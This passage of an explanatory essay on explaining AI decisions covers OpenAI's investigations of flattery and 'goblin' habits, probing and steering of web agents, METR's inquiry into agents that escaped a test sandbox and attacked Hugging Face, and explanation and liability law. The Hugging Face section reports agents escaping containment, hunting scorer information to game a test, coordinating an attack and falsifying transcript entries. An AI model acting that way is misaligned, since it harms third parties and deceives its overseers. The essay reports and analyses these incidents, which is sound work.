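OpenAI's explanation of which change was responsible is a guess. The company calls it an "early assessment" and writes that each change "may have played a part". Each had looked beneficial by itself, so the fault may have come from a combination, as with the loan network that refuses only applicants with two particular entries. To find out, the company would have had to train versions with some of the changes and not others, and three changes have eight possible combinations. OpenAI doesn't report such a test.

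OpenAI's trials with users had also gone well. Those trials relied partly on the same thumbs-up buttons as the training, so if people reward flattery, both would have favoured it. Before the launch, some of the company's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off.

### The goblins

There is better evidence about a stranger habit, ChatGPT's references to goblins and gremlins. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a researcher who had noticed these creatures in its metaphors asked colleagues to count them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, and of "gremlin" by 52%.

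The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and this time the company looked at where it occurred. ChatGPT users could then choose from several personalities, including one called "Nerdy". Responses with this personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest. The instructions for this personality asked for playful language, so some of the difference came from the instructions rather than from training.

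To look for a cause in training, the investigators compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words, and checked how each reward had scored them. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets they examined. Differences between tasks can't explain this, because each comparison was between answers to the same task.

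Goblins also turned up when nobody had selected the Nerdy personality. The investigators tracked how often the model mentioned them during training, with and without the Nerdy instructions, and found that both rates rose in nearly the same proportion. OpenAI writes that "the evidence suggests" the habit spread from the Nerdy training to the rest of the model. One likely route is that developers reused the model's own answers as training examples, and a search of the examples for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. But both rates could also have risen because of a common cause, such as another reward that favoured whimsy.

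When OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, mentions of the creatures in GPT-5.4 fell. This confirms that the personality produced many of them, but it does not test the training explanation, because the weights had not changed. GPT-5.5 never had the personality and mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4, as one would expect if the habit was in the weights by then. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. A comparison with a model trained without the reward would settle the question, but the account gives no figures for one.

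### One refusal or a thousand

The goblin investigators had a huge number of answers, which they could count and compare by personality, reward score and stage of training. A pattern across that many answers is unlikely to be due to chance. If they had started from a single answer containing "little goblin", they could not have ruled out that the model had picked at random between two harmless metaphors.

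The lender's developer would find the same. Suppose he trains ten networks with the files of the suspect loan officers and ten without them, all with different seeds, and tests them on 1,000 applicants who have moved often. With the files, the networks refuse 60% of these people on average, and without them 45%. If the rate typically varies by three percentage points between networks in the same group, the standard error of the difference is

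$$3 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{10} + \tfrac{1}{10}} \approx 1.3 \text{ points}$$

and a drop of 15 points is far outside it. The developer has shown that these files make networks harsher on people who move.

Now he runs the refused applicant's form through the same 20 networks. Six of the ten trained with the files refuse the applicant, as do four of the ten trained without them. The difference is 20 points, but its standard error for a single form is about 22 points, so it could easily be chance. He would need about 50 networks in each group to distinguish a difference of that size from chance. A lender with a small classifier could train that many. Nobody could train 100 copies of a leading language model to explain one refusal, and even then the result would describe networks of that kind in general, and the one that refused the applicant is only one of them.

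## Explaining what an agent did over many steps

A lender might let the language model collect the evidence as well as judge it. The model would look up the applicant's credit file, open his bank statements, email his employer and then choose "approve", "refuse" or "refer". Developers call this kind of system an agent. It acts through software tools over many steps, and the result of each step becomes part of the input for the next.

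At step $t$, the model picks an action $a_t$ based on its history $h_t$, which holds the task and everything it has done and seen so far. The action changes the environment $E_t$ (the websites, files and inboxes within the agent's reach), and the environment returns an observation $o_{t+1}$:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t), \qquad (E_{t+1},\, o_{t+1}) = f(E_t, a_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = (h_t,\, a_t,\, o_{t+1})$$

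Here $\pi$ is the network together with its selection rule. Input attribution and attribution graphs apply only to the first equation. They can help explain why the model chose an action given its history, but the model's earlier choices produced part of that history.

Suppose that at step 3 the agent opens the credit file of another man with the applicant's name, and at step 19 it refuses the applicant. A developer who examines step 19 correctly finds that the refusal depended on the large debts in the file. Nothing about step 19 looks wrong, because the mistake happened at step 3.

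Running the task again may not reproduce what the agent did. If each of the 19 steps has a 95% chance of coming out as before, the agent repeats the full sequence only 38% of the time. The environment may also have changed, since the employer has already answered one email and may answer a second differently. A developer can save a copy of the lender's files, but not of somebody else's website.

If the lender did save everything the agent saw, the developer can restart it just before step 3. Suppose the developer does this 100 times. The agent opens the wrong file in 40 runs and refuses the applicant in 36 of those. In the other 60 runs, it opens the right file and refuses him in six. Every run began from the same input, so chance decided which file the agent opened, and the comparison is nearly as good as an experiment. The comparison is weaker if the model wrote some reasoning before choosing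 the file, because that text stays in the history and could also influence later steps. To separate the effect of the file from that of the reasoning, the developer can keep the same reasoning in every run and make the agent open the wrong file in some runs and the right file in others.

### Web agents that chose buttons that were not there

Looking inside the network might reveal why an agent took a wrong step. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* They studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with seven billion weights, as it carried out tasks on live websites. At each step, their software listed the actions that the page allowed, and the prompt told the model in capital letters to choose only from the list. Over 300 episodes of at most ten page interactions each, 32.6% of the model's 2,071 actions were not on the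 list. One task was to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of CarMax, a car dealer. The model tried to type into a search box, which was not a listed action, when it could have clicked the "Shop" link.

The invented elements often had names such as "Search", "Explore" or "Find". The researchers converted the activity of the middle layers into words by applying the network's final step to it early. In the failed cases, the later layers settled on these generic labels, and the Chinese word for "search" often appeared a few layers before the English one. The model seems to have followed a general plan for using websites, even though the plan did not fit the page. This describes the error well but doesn't explain why the model followed the general plan on a third of the steps and not on the rest.

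They next looked for signs in the network's activity that an invented action was coming. They used linear probes, simple classifiers that each compute a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream. The researchers fitted the weights so that the sum would be high before invented actions and low before valid ones, then tested the probes on 356 actions from other episodes. At the end of the prompt, before the model had written any tokens, the best probe had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.80, compared with 0.5 for guessing. This means that, given one invented action and one valid action picked at random, the probe scores the invented one higher 80% of the time.

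The warning sign was therefore present early, but the model may not have used it. For example, the probe could have detected that a page had no search box. An invented search box would be more likely on such a page, even if the model didn't use that information when choosing. Barez and colleagues urge researchers to be careful about what they conclude from finding information in a network.

To test for a causal role, Aghzal and colleagues changed the residual stream $h$ while the model was writing:

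$$h' = h + \alpha\,\hat{v}$$

The direction $\hat{v}$ points from the probe's "invented" side to its "valid" side, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. This is called steering. The best results came from a different probe, trained at the point where the model begins to name the page element. Steering along its direction corrected 85% of the invented actions and turned 7% of the valid ones into invented ones. If those rates held for 1,000 actions like the ones in the study, 326 errors would fall to about 95, and half of those would be new. Steering along the early probe's direction corrected at most 41.5% of the invented actions.

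An error counted as "corrected" if the new action was on the list, even if that action was useless for the task. The published percentages are consistent with a test of only 41 errors, of which steering corrected 35. If the test was that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 93%.

The researchers then looked for the parts of the network that caused the errors. When they amplified a single MLP layer tenfold on valid steps, the model did produce invalid actions, but these included strings of nonsense characters, unlike the plausible "Search" that appeared in the natural errors. They also adjusted many combinations of attention and MLP layers. The best combination corrected only 8.9% of the errors, which suggests that the computation behind them is spread across much of the network.

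The relevant part of the input was just as hard to pin down. Scrambling the network's internal representation of the list of actions had a large effect on errors involving "Search", while scrambling that of the task description had almost none. But this did not show what in the list caused the errors. On valid steps, the importance of the list varied. In about half of them, the agent had used the same page element before and could copy it from its own history, so scrambling the list changed nothing.

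Comparing a good run directly with a bad one also failed. The researchers took steps on which the model had chosen a valid action, deleted that action from the list and reran each step. The model then invented an action in only 38% of cases. One step later, the original and altered runs chose the same action in 28% of pairs, and by then they were often on quite different pages. Two unaltered runs on live websites would also diverge somewhat, so the deletion didn't cause all of this divergence. Whatever the cause, the developer has no matching pair of steps to compare.

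Finally, they presented the same tasks and page elements as a numbered list instead of in JSON, a data format that programs use. Steering along the same direction corrected 58% of the errors, down from 85%, and still broke 7% of the valid actions. The direction had captured something about the original layout as well as the error.

Aghzal and colleagues could thus predict many errors and correct most of them without being able to explain them. A developer can predict an error from a signal that tends to accompany it, and correct it with a change that affects it, even if that change doesn't reverse the original cause. An explanation would have to state what on this page made the model fall back on its general plan, and it should still hold if the layout changed. Even without an explanation, a company could use the probe to pause an agent and ask a person to confirm the next action.

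The study covers one small model and one kind of error. A larger model might make this error through a more compact mechanism, or rarely make it at all. The study also didn't use attribution graphs, which might have shown more of the intermediate steps.

### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. Agents taking one of these tests got out of their isolated environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to. OpenAI let two employees of METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate on its premises for six days. The three investigators published their findings on 26 August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR accepted no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free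 access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be looking more for information about the program that scored the test than for the test's answers. "Motive" here means the goals that appear in the agents' written reasoning and fit what they did.

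The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken in the way the test requires. Agents given these programs began to look for other ways to pass. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the secret codes that counted as answers. But in their reasoning, they assumed that the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject any code they had not obtained in the required way. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have just submitted the codes.

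A developer who examined only the test software could not have found this motive, because it rested on a check that did not exist. The assumption appears in what the agents wrote, and their behaviour also suggests they held it, since agents that already had the codes had little reason to break into another company to steal them. One agent, which was assigning work to the others, stopped pursuing the attack when a search found no link between Hugging Face and the test. Its transcript ends soon afterwards, though, so it may only have reached the end of its run.

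The evidence for "more than the answers" is weaker. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied on agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. These readers labelled the apparent reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. They found an interest in the scorer in 97 and an interest in solutions or in records of other attempts in 89. At least 86 agents must have had both labels, so the labels barely separate the two motives. When each agent was assigned one main motive, about 60% fell under the scorer and about 30% under solutions or records. METR considers the two motives hard to tell apart in many cases and did not have time to check the labels carefully.

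Agents also influenced one another. Of the 100 transcripts, 25 were labeled as involving an assignment from another agent, and 21 as involving a wish to help the group. After an early breakthrough, the share of the message board's established users taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%. Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and one of them went ahead anyway, writing "task impossible, peers doing it". Why a particular agent joined is therefore a different question from why the attack happened. Stopping any one agent might have changed little, because others quickly reproduced what it had found.

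METR says it is less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand. Its analysis agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, such as missing a large amount of data for one chart. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts they read. GPT-5.6 Sol was itself one of the two models in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents, and METR could not rule out that it had given a misleading picture. About 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that the agents had falsified. METR found only small, obvious trials of falsification, but more skilful ones would have been harder to detect.

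An experiment could have tested the motive directly by putting the same model in a sealed copy of the situation, telling half the agents that the scorer read only the final code, and counting how many still looked for information about the scorer. But about 95% of the agents had run on an internal research model that OpenAI deactivated and encrypted after the incident. Because METR could not run that model, METR's account of the motive depends mainly on written reasoning, which can leave out influences that changed what a model did.

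OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, calls the agents' actions a byproduct of their attempts to solve the tests. It says the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions, which puts more weight on the answers than METR does. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the actions were misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. "Trying to solve the tests" could describe an agent looking for a real solution or one trying to fool the scorer. Removing the impossible tasks might be enough to stop the first agent, but the second might also cheat on a task that was merely difficult.

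Readers can check METR's interpretation more easily than OpenAI's because METR quotes passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited METR to thirty verbatim extracts, so METR had to paraphrase other passages. The forum post *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* points out that OpenAI's own report quotes essentially none of the reasoning.

### From "this happened" to "this caused it"

Investigators of an incident may have to establish both the order of events and their causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that a draft European code of practice asked for the "chain of events" behind an incident as well as a "root cause analysis". The second takes far more evidence than the first:

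| Claim about an agent | Evidence it needs | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| It did this | Records that the agent could not alter, ideally from both sides | Firm for the main events |
| It had read this beforehand | Its full input at each step, in order | Mostly available, with some times reconstructed |
| It wrote that this was its reason | The original reasoning, not a summary | Available for most of the agents involved |
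| The reason fits what it did elsewhere | Many runs, with labels that people have checked | Partly, since AI did most of the labelling |
| It would have acted differently without this | Reruns from a saved state with one thing changed | Neither METR nor OpenAI describes such a test |
| Training gave it this tendency | Models trained with and without the suspected cause | Unresolved |

People often use evidence for one claim to support a stronger one. In the loan example, a log showing that the agent opened the wrong credit file before refusing the applicant establishes only the order of those events. The 100 continuations from step 3 support the stronger claim that opening the file led to the refusal. If the agent had written "his debts are too high", it would have accurately reported what it had read, but it would not have revealed that the debts belonged to someone else.

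The same problem affects claims about training. According to OpenAI, some of the behaviour first appeared two months before the attack. On 8 May, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that it could not complete without internet access, and it tried to get around the restriction. Four days later, another agent left a note asking others to upload a file it lacked. By the next day, more agents were finding and leaving such notes, which grew into a message board. The research model behind most of the July attack was in training during this period.

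Training may therefore have rewarded agents for using the message board, but the dates alone can't establish that. OpenAI would have to check whether the training runs in which agents used the board earned higher scores, and then train a comparable model without those runs. Another possible explanation is that OpenAI had trained agents to work together in some situations, as one of its researchers told METR, and that this habit carried over to the test. If so, deleting the runs with the message board would not remove the tendency.

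METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a root cause investigation should establish, among other things, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. METR expects that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

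## What the law asks of a developer who cannot give a reason

An American lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete loan application, and an applicant it refuses has a right to specific reasons. Few lenders could trace a neural network's internal calculation in that time, and the reasons have to be short enough to fit in a letter.

Most duties to explain a decision fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses a model to decide, not on the developer who built it. But if a lender rents a model, how well it can explain a decision depends on what the supplier lets it record and test.

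In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places the duty to explain an automated decision on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use someone's personal data. This may be a company an applicant has never dealt with. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a note by the law firm Arthur Cox, describes a 2023 judgment about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The judges held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. A firm that runs a scoring network on applicants' data can therefore owe them an explanation, while a developer who only sells the software generally doesn't.

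### A phone contract in Austria

An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. The firm told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the information it sent her showed very good credit standing. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this information did not explain her score. The firm provided no further information, and her attempt to enforce the ruling led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's 2025 judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

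The GDPR gives people in her position a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The judges read this as a right to an explanation, in plain and concise language, of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, so that she can contest the decision. A complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company can't avoid the duty by saying that its system is complex. The judges added that the Austrian court could accept a statement of how much the result would have changed if her data had been different.

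A developer can often produce such a statement without understanding the network. In the loan example, one extra run showed that listing one address instead of three halved the probability of refusal.

Because of the word "actually", the firm still has to explain the difference if its real scoring method gave a different result from the equal weighting it had described.

An expert appointed by the court in Vienna wanted the firm to disclose more, including the formula, the customer's value for each factor, and a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. The customer could have used that list to check whether the explanation was true, but the Court of Justice did not give her a right to it. If a company says that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the material to the data-protection authority or a court,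 which decides how much the customer may see. An official may therefore be able to check an explanation even when the customer cannot. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the judges ruled out such a blanket exclusion.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so a lender might try to avoid it by having an employee make the final decision. Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* leaves less room for this because it covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, an unofficial guide, notes that this includes decisions with a human in the loop. Euronews (2025) lists the assessment of loan applications among the high-risk uses. Anyone significantly and adversely affected by such a decision can require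 the deployer to explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken".

It is less clear when this right begins. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus amendments postponed other parts of the Act. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation (2025/0359) including testing requirements*, the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 and set fixed dates for Chapter III, which contains most duties for high-risk systems. The date for uses such as loan assessment is 2 December 2027, which Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* had given as the latest possible date under the original proposal.

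However, Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* says that the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 has not changed. On that reading, applicants already have the right. A lender could reply that the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in Chapter III, so no system counts as high-risk until that chapter applies. A court may have to decide which reading is right.

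If the right already applies, a lender could owe applicants an explanation for 16 months while its supplier has no matching duty under the Act to help. Article 13, which requires developers of high-risk systems to give deployers the information they need to interpret the output, is in Chapter III. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* also reports a grace period for the deployer's duty to inform people about the use of such a system. An applicant could therefore have a right to an explanation without knowing that the system was used, unless the decision was fully automated, in which case the GDPR separately requires the controller to tell them.

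### The American rule on refused credit

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give the principal reasons for refusing credit. It isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, according to the regulation as quoted in BankersOnline's *Reg B adverse action*.

The federal regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, publishes official comments on the rule. Under its *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must name a factor such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with credit. But the lender needn't say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The bureau sets no fixed number of reasons, but says more than four are unlikely to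 help.

The comments also describe two ways to pick the reasons from a score. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Suppose a scorecard gives points for each factor:

| Factor | This applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
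| Address history | 10 | 30 | 35 |
| Debts | 20 | 35 | 50 |

Compared with people who just passed, he is 20 points short on address history and 15 on debts, so address history comes first. Compared with all applicants, he is 25 points short on address history and 30 on debts, so debts come first. The lender may use either method. With two factors it can name both, but with 20 factors the two methods could produce different lists of four.

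A neural network doesn't assign separate points to each factor. A lender can calculate substitutes, such as Shapley values, but the comments allow other methods only if their results are "substantially similar" to those of one of the two methods above. Without points for each factor, the lender has no obvious way to check whether they are.

In May 2022, the CFPB (2022) announced a circular stating that lenders must give specific reasons even if they use complex algorithms. This applied even to models so opaque that the lender could not accurately identify the reasons (Greenberg Traurig, *CFPB Circular 2022-03*). The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with a later one on the use of standard forms (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*).

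The circular only interpreted the regulation, so its withdrawal did not change the regulation. The official comments still require accurate reasons and contain no exception for complex models. A copy of the regulation's appendix on CustomsMobile, last checked for updates in August 2026, still says that a lender can't comply by ticking the closest reason on a standard form if the real one isn't listed. The withdrawal may make enforcement less likely, but it does not exempt a lender who cannot identify the reasons for a refusal.

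The three rules treat the same explanation differently:

| Rule | Formula alone | List of main factors | Changed-input example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | No | Probably too little by itself | Yes, if the national court finds it clear enough |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Probably not | May cover the main elements, but not the system's role | Probably, with a description of the system's role |
| Regulation B | No | Yes, if accurate and specific | Only if it names the principal reasons |

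The entries for Article 86 are inferences from its wording.

### Two letters to a refused applicant

Suppose the network gives "refuse" a probability of 0.62 and the lender always picks the more probable output. The developer has found that listing one address would have led to approval, while halving the debts would have changed nothing. An American lender could truthfully give "address history" as the principal reason. A European lender could write:

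> An automated system assessed your application using your income, debts, address history and employment. It refuses an application when its score for refusal is higher than its score for approval. You listed three addresses in the past two years. If you had listed one and the rest of your form had been the same, it would have approved you.

The lender can check every sentence of this letter without knowing what the network computed. The letter leaves out the reason the network counts addresses against people, and the fact that an equally accurate network trained from a different random seed might have approved him. None of the three rules clearly requires the lender to include either point.

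If the lender instead wrote "your debts are too high", perhaps because a language model gave that reason when asked, the letter would look just as compliant, but it would break the American accuracy requirement and would not describe the principles "actually applied".

If the system had picked "refer" and an employee had then refused the loan, the American comments would require the letter to give reasons from both the factors in the score and those the employee reviewed.

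It is harder to write a truthful letter after a random draw. In the earlier example, the system drew "refuse" although the network gave it only 36.5%, against 54.5% for "approve". The logits for the form with one address put the probability of refusal at 21.6%. The lender could truthfully write:

> Your address history raised the chance of refusal from about 22% to about 37%. The system then chose at random. It would have been more likely to approve an identical application than to refuse it.

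If the lender saved the random numbers, it could add the result of replaying the draw.

In Europe, the random draw is part of the procedure that the lender "actually applied", so the letter should mention it. The American comments are harder to apply, because they assume that the reasons for a refusal are factors in the applicant's record, and a random number isn't one. "Address history" would accurately describe a factor that the system scored. But a letter that gave only this reason would omit the draw, which was the only difference between him and an identical applicant whom the system approved. The comments forbid lenders to omit a factor that was a principal reason, but they don't discuss random selection. A lender who doesn't want to send such a letter could replace sampling with greedy selection, which would have approved this form.

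### Legally adequate and still misleading

A reason can satisfy the American rule and still mislead the applicant about what to change. A letter that gives "address history" and "length of employment" as its reasons is accurate whether the network rejects applicants with either problem or only those with both. The applicant therefore can't tell whether fixing one would be enough.

Some would say that this is acceptable because the law serves practical purposes. In its withdrawn circular on standard forms, the CFPB wrote that these notices help prevent and identify discrimination, and help applicants improve their credit or correct a lender's mistakes. For those purposes, a short reason that points to the right part of the form is more useful than a faithful account of thousands of neurons. The law doesn't require more when people decide, either. Nobody can inspect a loan officer's brain,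 and when an officer refuses an application, the American comments require only that the reasons relate to the factors the officer actually reviewed.

The opposing view starts from the same purposes. An applicant who spends a year paying off debts that made no difference has gained nothing from the letter. A letter that cites debts could also hide the network's use of nationality. Because explanation methods often disagree, lenders have some freedom to choose which reason to give. The comparison with loan officers also has a weakness, because no one can make an officer decide the same case again with one fact changed and no memory of the first decision, but a developer can do this with a network in seconds.

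The practical argument justifies short explanations but not untested ones. A letter can leave out nearly everything the network did and still be accurate about the factor it names. The lender can check this by changing that factor on similar forms. The European judgment and the American comments both require an accurate explanation, but neither prescribes such a test. A lender could therefore name a factor that the network received as input but that had no effect on the result, and the applicant would have no way of knowing that it was not a principal reason.

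### When the producer pays for opacity

When a system injures someone and nobody can say why, product liability law determines who bears the loss. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, treats software as a product. It covers products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. That is also the deadline for member states to pass the necessary laws. By June, only Hungary had done so, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*.

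The directive will not help the refused applicant, because it covers death, injury, property damage, loss of private data and the financial losses that result from these, but not the refusal of a loan. He could instead seek compensation for a breach of the GDPR or sue under national law. The European Commission had proposed an AI Liability Directive to fill gaps in the ordinary rules, but withdrew it in the second half of 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*).

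Suppose a patient's insulin pump uses a neural network to set each dose, and she falls seriously ill after an overdose. She has to prove that the pump was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused her illness. She doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but the defect and its role in her illness are hard to prove without access to the network.

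If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the pump's records and test results. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form, so a disk containing the network's weights might not be enough. If the manufacturer fails to disclose the required evidence, the court presumes the pump was defective.

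The patient may still be unable to prove her case after disclosure. The court must then presume the defect, the causal link or both if she faces excessive difficulties in proving the point, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity, and shows that the defect or the link is likely. According to DataGuidance, she doesn't have to explain the AI system's specific characteristics to establish the difficulty. But she won't win just because the pump contains an opaque network. She also needs evidence such as a record of a large dose when her blood sugar was already low.

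The manufacturer can rebut the presumption. If nobody can explain the dose, though, the manufacturer loses a case that the patient would have lost under the ordinary burden of proof.

The manufacturer can rebut the presumption without a complete account of the network. If the patient blames a particular software fault, for example, the manufacturer can correct that fault and run the pump's recorded readings through the network again. If the dose comes out the same, the fault probably didn't cause the overdose. This test requires the original readings and the exact version of the network. Some companies might keep few records because the duty of disclosure covers only evidence they have. They would then have little to rebut the presumption with, and the missing records could help the patient show that proof was excessively difficult.

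The manufacturer may also have a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Testing can reveal that a pump gives overdoses even if nobody knows why, so the manufacturer could not rely on this defence just because nobody can explain neural networks. The directive lets member states exclude the defence in some circumstances.

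If the pump's maker bought the network from another company, the patient can still sue the maker. She can also sue the network's developer if a defect in the network made the pump defective. The directive does not make a hospital liable if it only used the pump.

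## Relying on a system without reasons, or building one that can give them

A lender that struggles to explain a neural network's refusals could switch to a simpler model whose rules fit on a page. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that decisions about bail, credit and medical care should come from models people can read directly, because explanations added afterwards can mislead. In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London took nearly the opposite position on medical care. Doctors often can't say how a treatment works, and he thinks it is enough for careful trials to show that it works.

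### The case for models that people can read

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If it imitated the original perfectly, the lender could replace the original with it. If the two models agree on 90% of applicants, the explanation is wrong for the other 10%, and applicants can't tell whether they are in that group.

An imitation can also give the right outputs for the wrong reasons. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS, the courtroom risk score. This model depended on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race, except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

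That objection doesn't apply to the test in which the developer changed three addresses to one and reran the network, since the network itself produced both results. Rudin objects to such tests because the person making the final decision often has information that the model lacks, and changing one input doesn't show how to combine that information with the model's output. For example, COMPAS doesn't account for the seriousness of the current crime, so the judge has to consider it separately, and Rudin thinks many judges may not know that COMPAS leaves it out.

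Her alternative to COMPAS has three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everybody else. A program called CORELS found these rules by minimising

$$\frac{\text{misclassified cases}}{\text{all cases}} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, the program adds a rule only if that rule corrects at least 1% of the training cases. On data from Broward County in Florida, the three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 entries. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of COMPAS forms ($1 - 0.99^{130}$) contain at least one mistake.

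Rudin found the same in credit scoring. In 2018 the company FICO held a competition to build a black box that predicts who will default, and then to explain it. She reports that readable models did just as well as black boxes on FICO's data, and one she helped build won a prize.

She suspects that this happens often. When a dataset allows many models of nearly equal accuracy, some of them are probably simple. The data don't settle which model is right, which is also why equally accurate networks can disagree about one applicant. Finding a simple model can still take a lot of computing and expert time. Her strongest evidence comes from tables of meaningful entries such as age and debts, where a network has less of an advantage than it does with pictures or text.

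### The case for testing instead

Doctors have prescribed lithium for half a century without knowing why it steadies a patient's mood. *“Just” accuracy?*, a paper on how hospitals allocate scarce resources, quotes London's remark that opaque decisions "are commonplace in medicine". Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long removed as much breast tissue as possible from cancer patients because their theory implied that this would make the disease return less often. A series of trials showed that the theory was false. London argues that if a hospital chooses a less accurate model because it is easier to understand, some patients will die of diseases that the more accurate model would have found.

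One neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The prediction was correct because hospitals sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, but using it to decide who needed that care would have been dangerous. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read, so that they could correct the weight it gave to asthma. London concludes instead that a hospital should test a system on the exact decision it will make and use it only for that decision.

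*Black-box assisted medical decisions* (Chan, 2023) answers London's lithium example. Chan argues that a doctor who can't explain a decision gives the patient less effective and less respectful care, even if the system is reliable. Chan would allow black boxes only for patients in dire straits, or where the doctor can confirm the result independently.

The comparison with lithium has another weakness. A doctor who can't say how lithium works can still say why she prescribed it to this patient, by citing the diagnosis and the trials. But if a network made the diagnosis, she may be able to say only that the network is usually right.

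### Equal accuracy, changing cases and contested decisions

London's argument rests on the harm that lower accuracy does, so it gives no reason to prefer an opaque model when a readable one is just as accurate. Rudin proposes that the law forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. Her milder proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. This would at least force companies to try one.

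The choice is harder if the opaque model is better. Suppose it finds 92 of every 100 tumours and a readable one finds 88. At some hospitals, however, the opaque model relies on a cue that doesn't hold, and there it finds only 80. If a fraction $q$ of hospitals are like this, the opaque model finds more tumours overall when

$$4(1-q) > 8q$$

that is, when fewer than a third of hospitals have the problem. The hospitals would have to measure $q$, and the figure can change whenever one of them buys new equipment.

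Rudin describes a network for chest x-rays that relied on the word "portable" in the images, which identified the type of machine and showed nothing about the patient's lungs. The network could have passed a test on more x-rays from the same hospitals, because they would have included the same cue. A drug like lithium is different because patients' bodies respond to it in much the same way from one year to the next, while a network may depend on habits and equipment that change without notice. A readable model makes it easier to spot a bad cue before it fails, but the model can still become less accurate when conditions change. For example, Rudin's three rules would remain clear but become less accurate if the police in Broward County began arresting different people.

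Accuracy is also a poor answer to someone who was denied a resource that went to another person. *"Just" accuracy?* argues that "procedural fairness demands explainability" when hospitals use AI to allocate resources. A patient who doesn't get the last intensive-care bed may accept that the system is right 95% of the time and still want to know whether it judged everyone by the same criteria. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* makes a similar point about withdrawing treatment, where disputes often arise because families don't know whether doctors think treatment is hopeless or are rationing it. It adds that a more accurate prediction may partly make up for the missing explanation.

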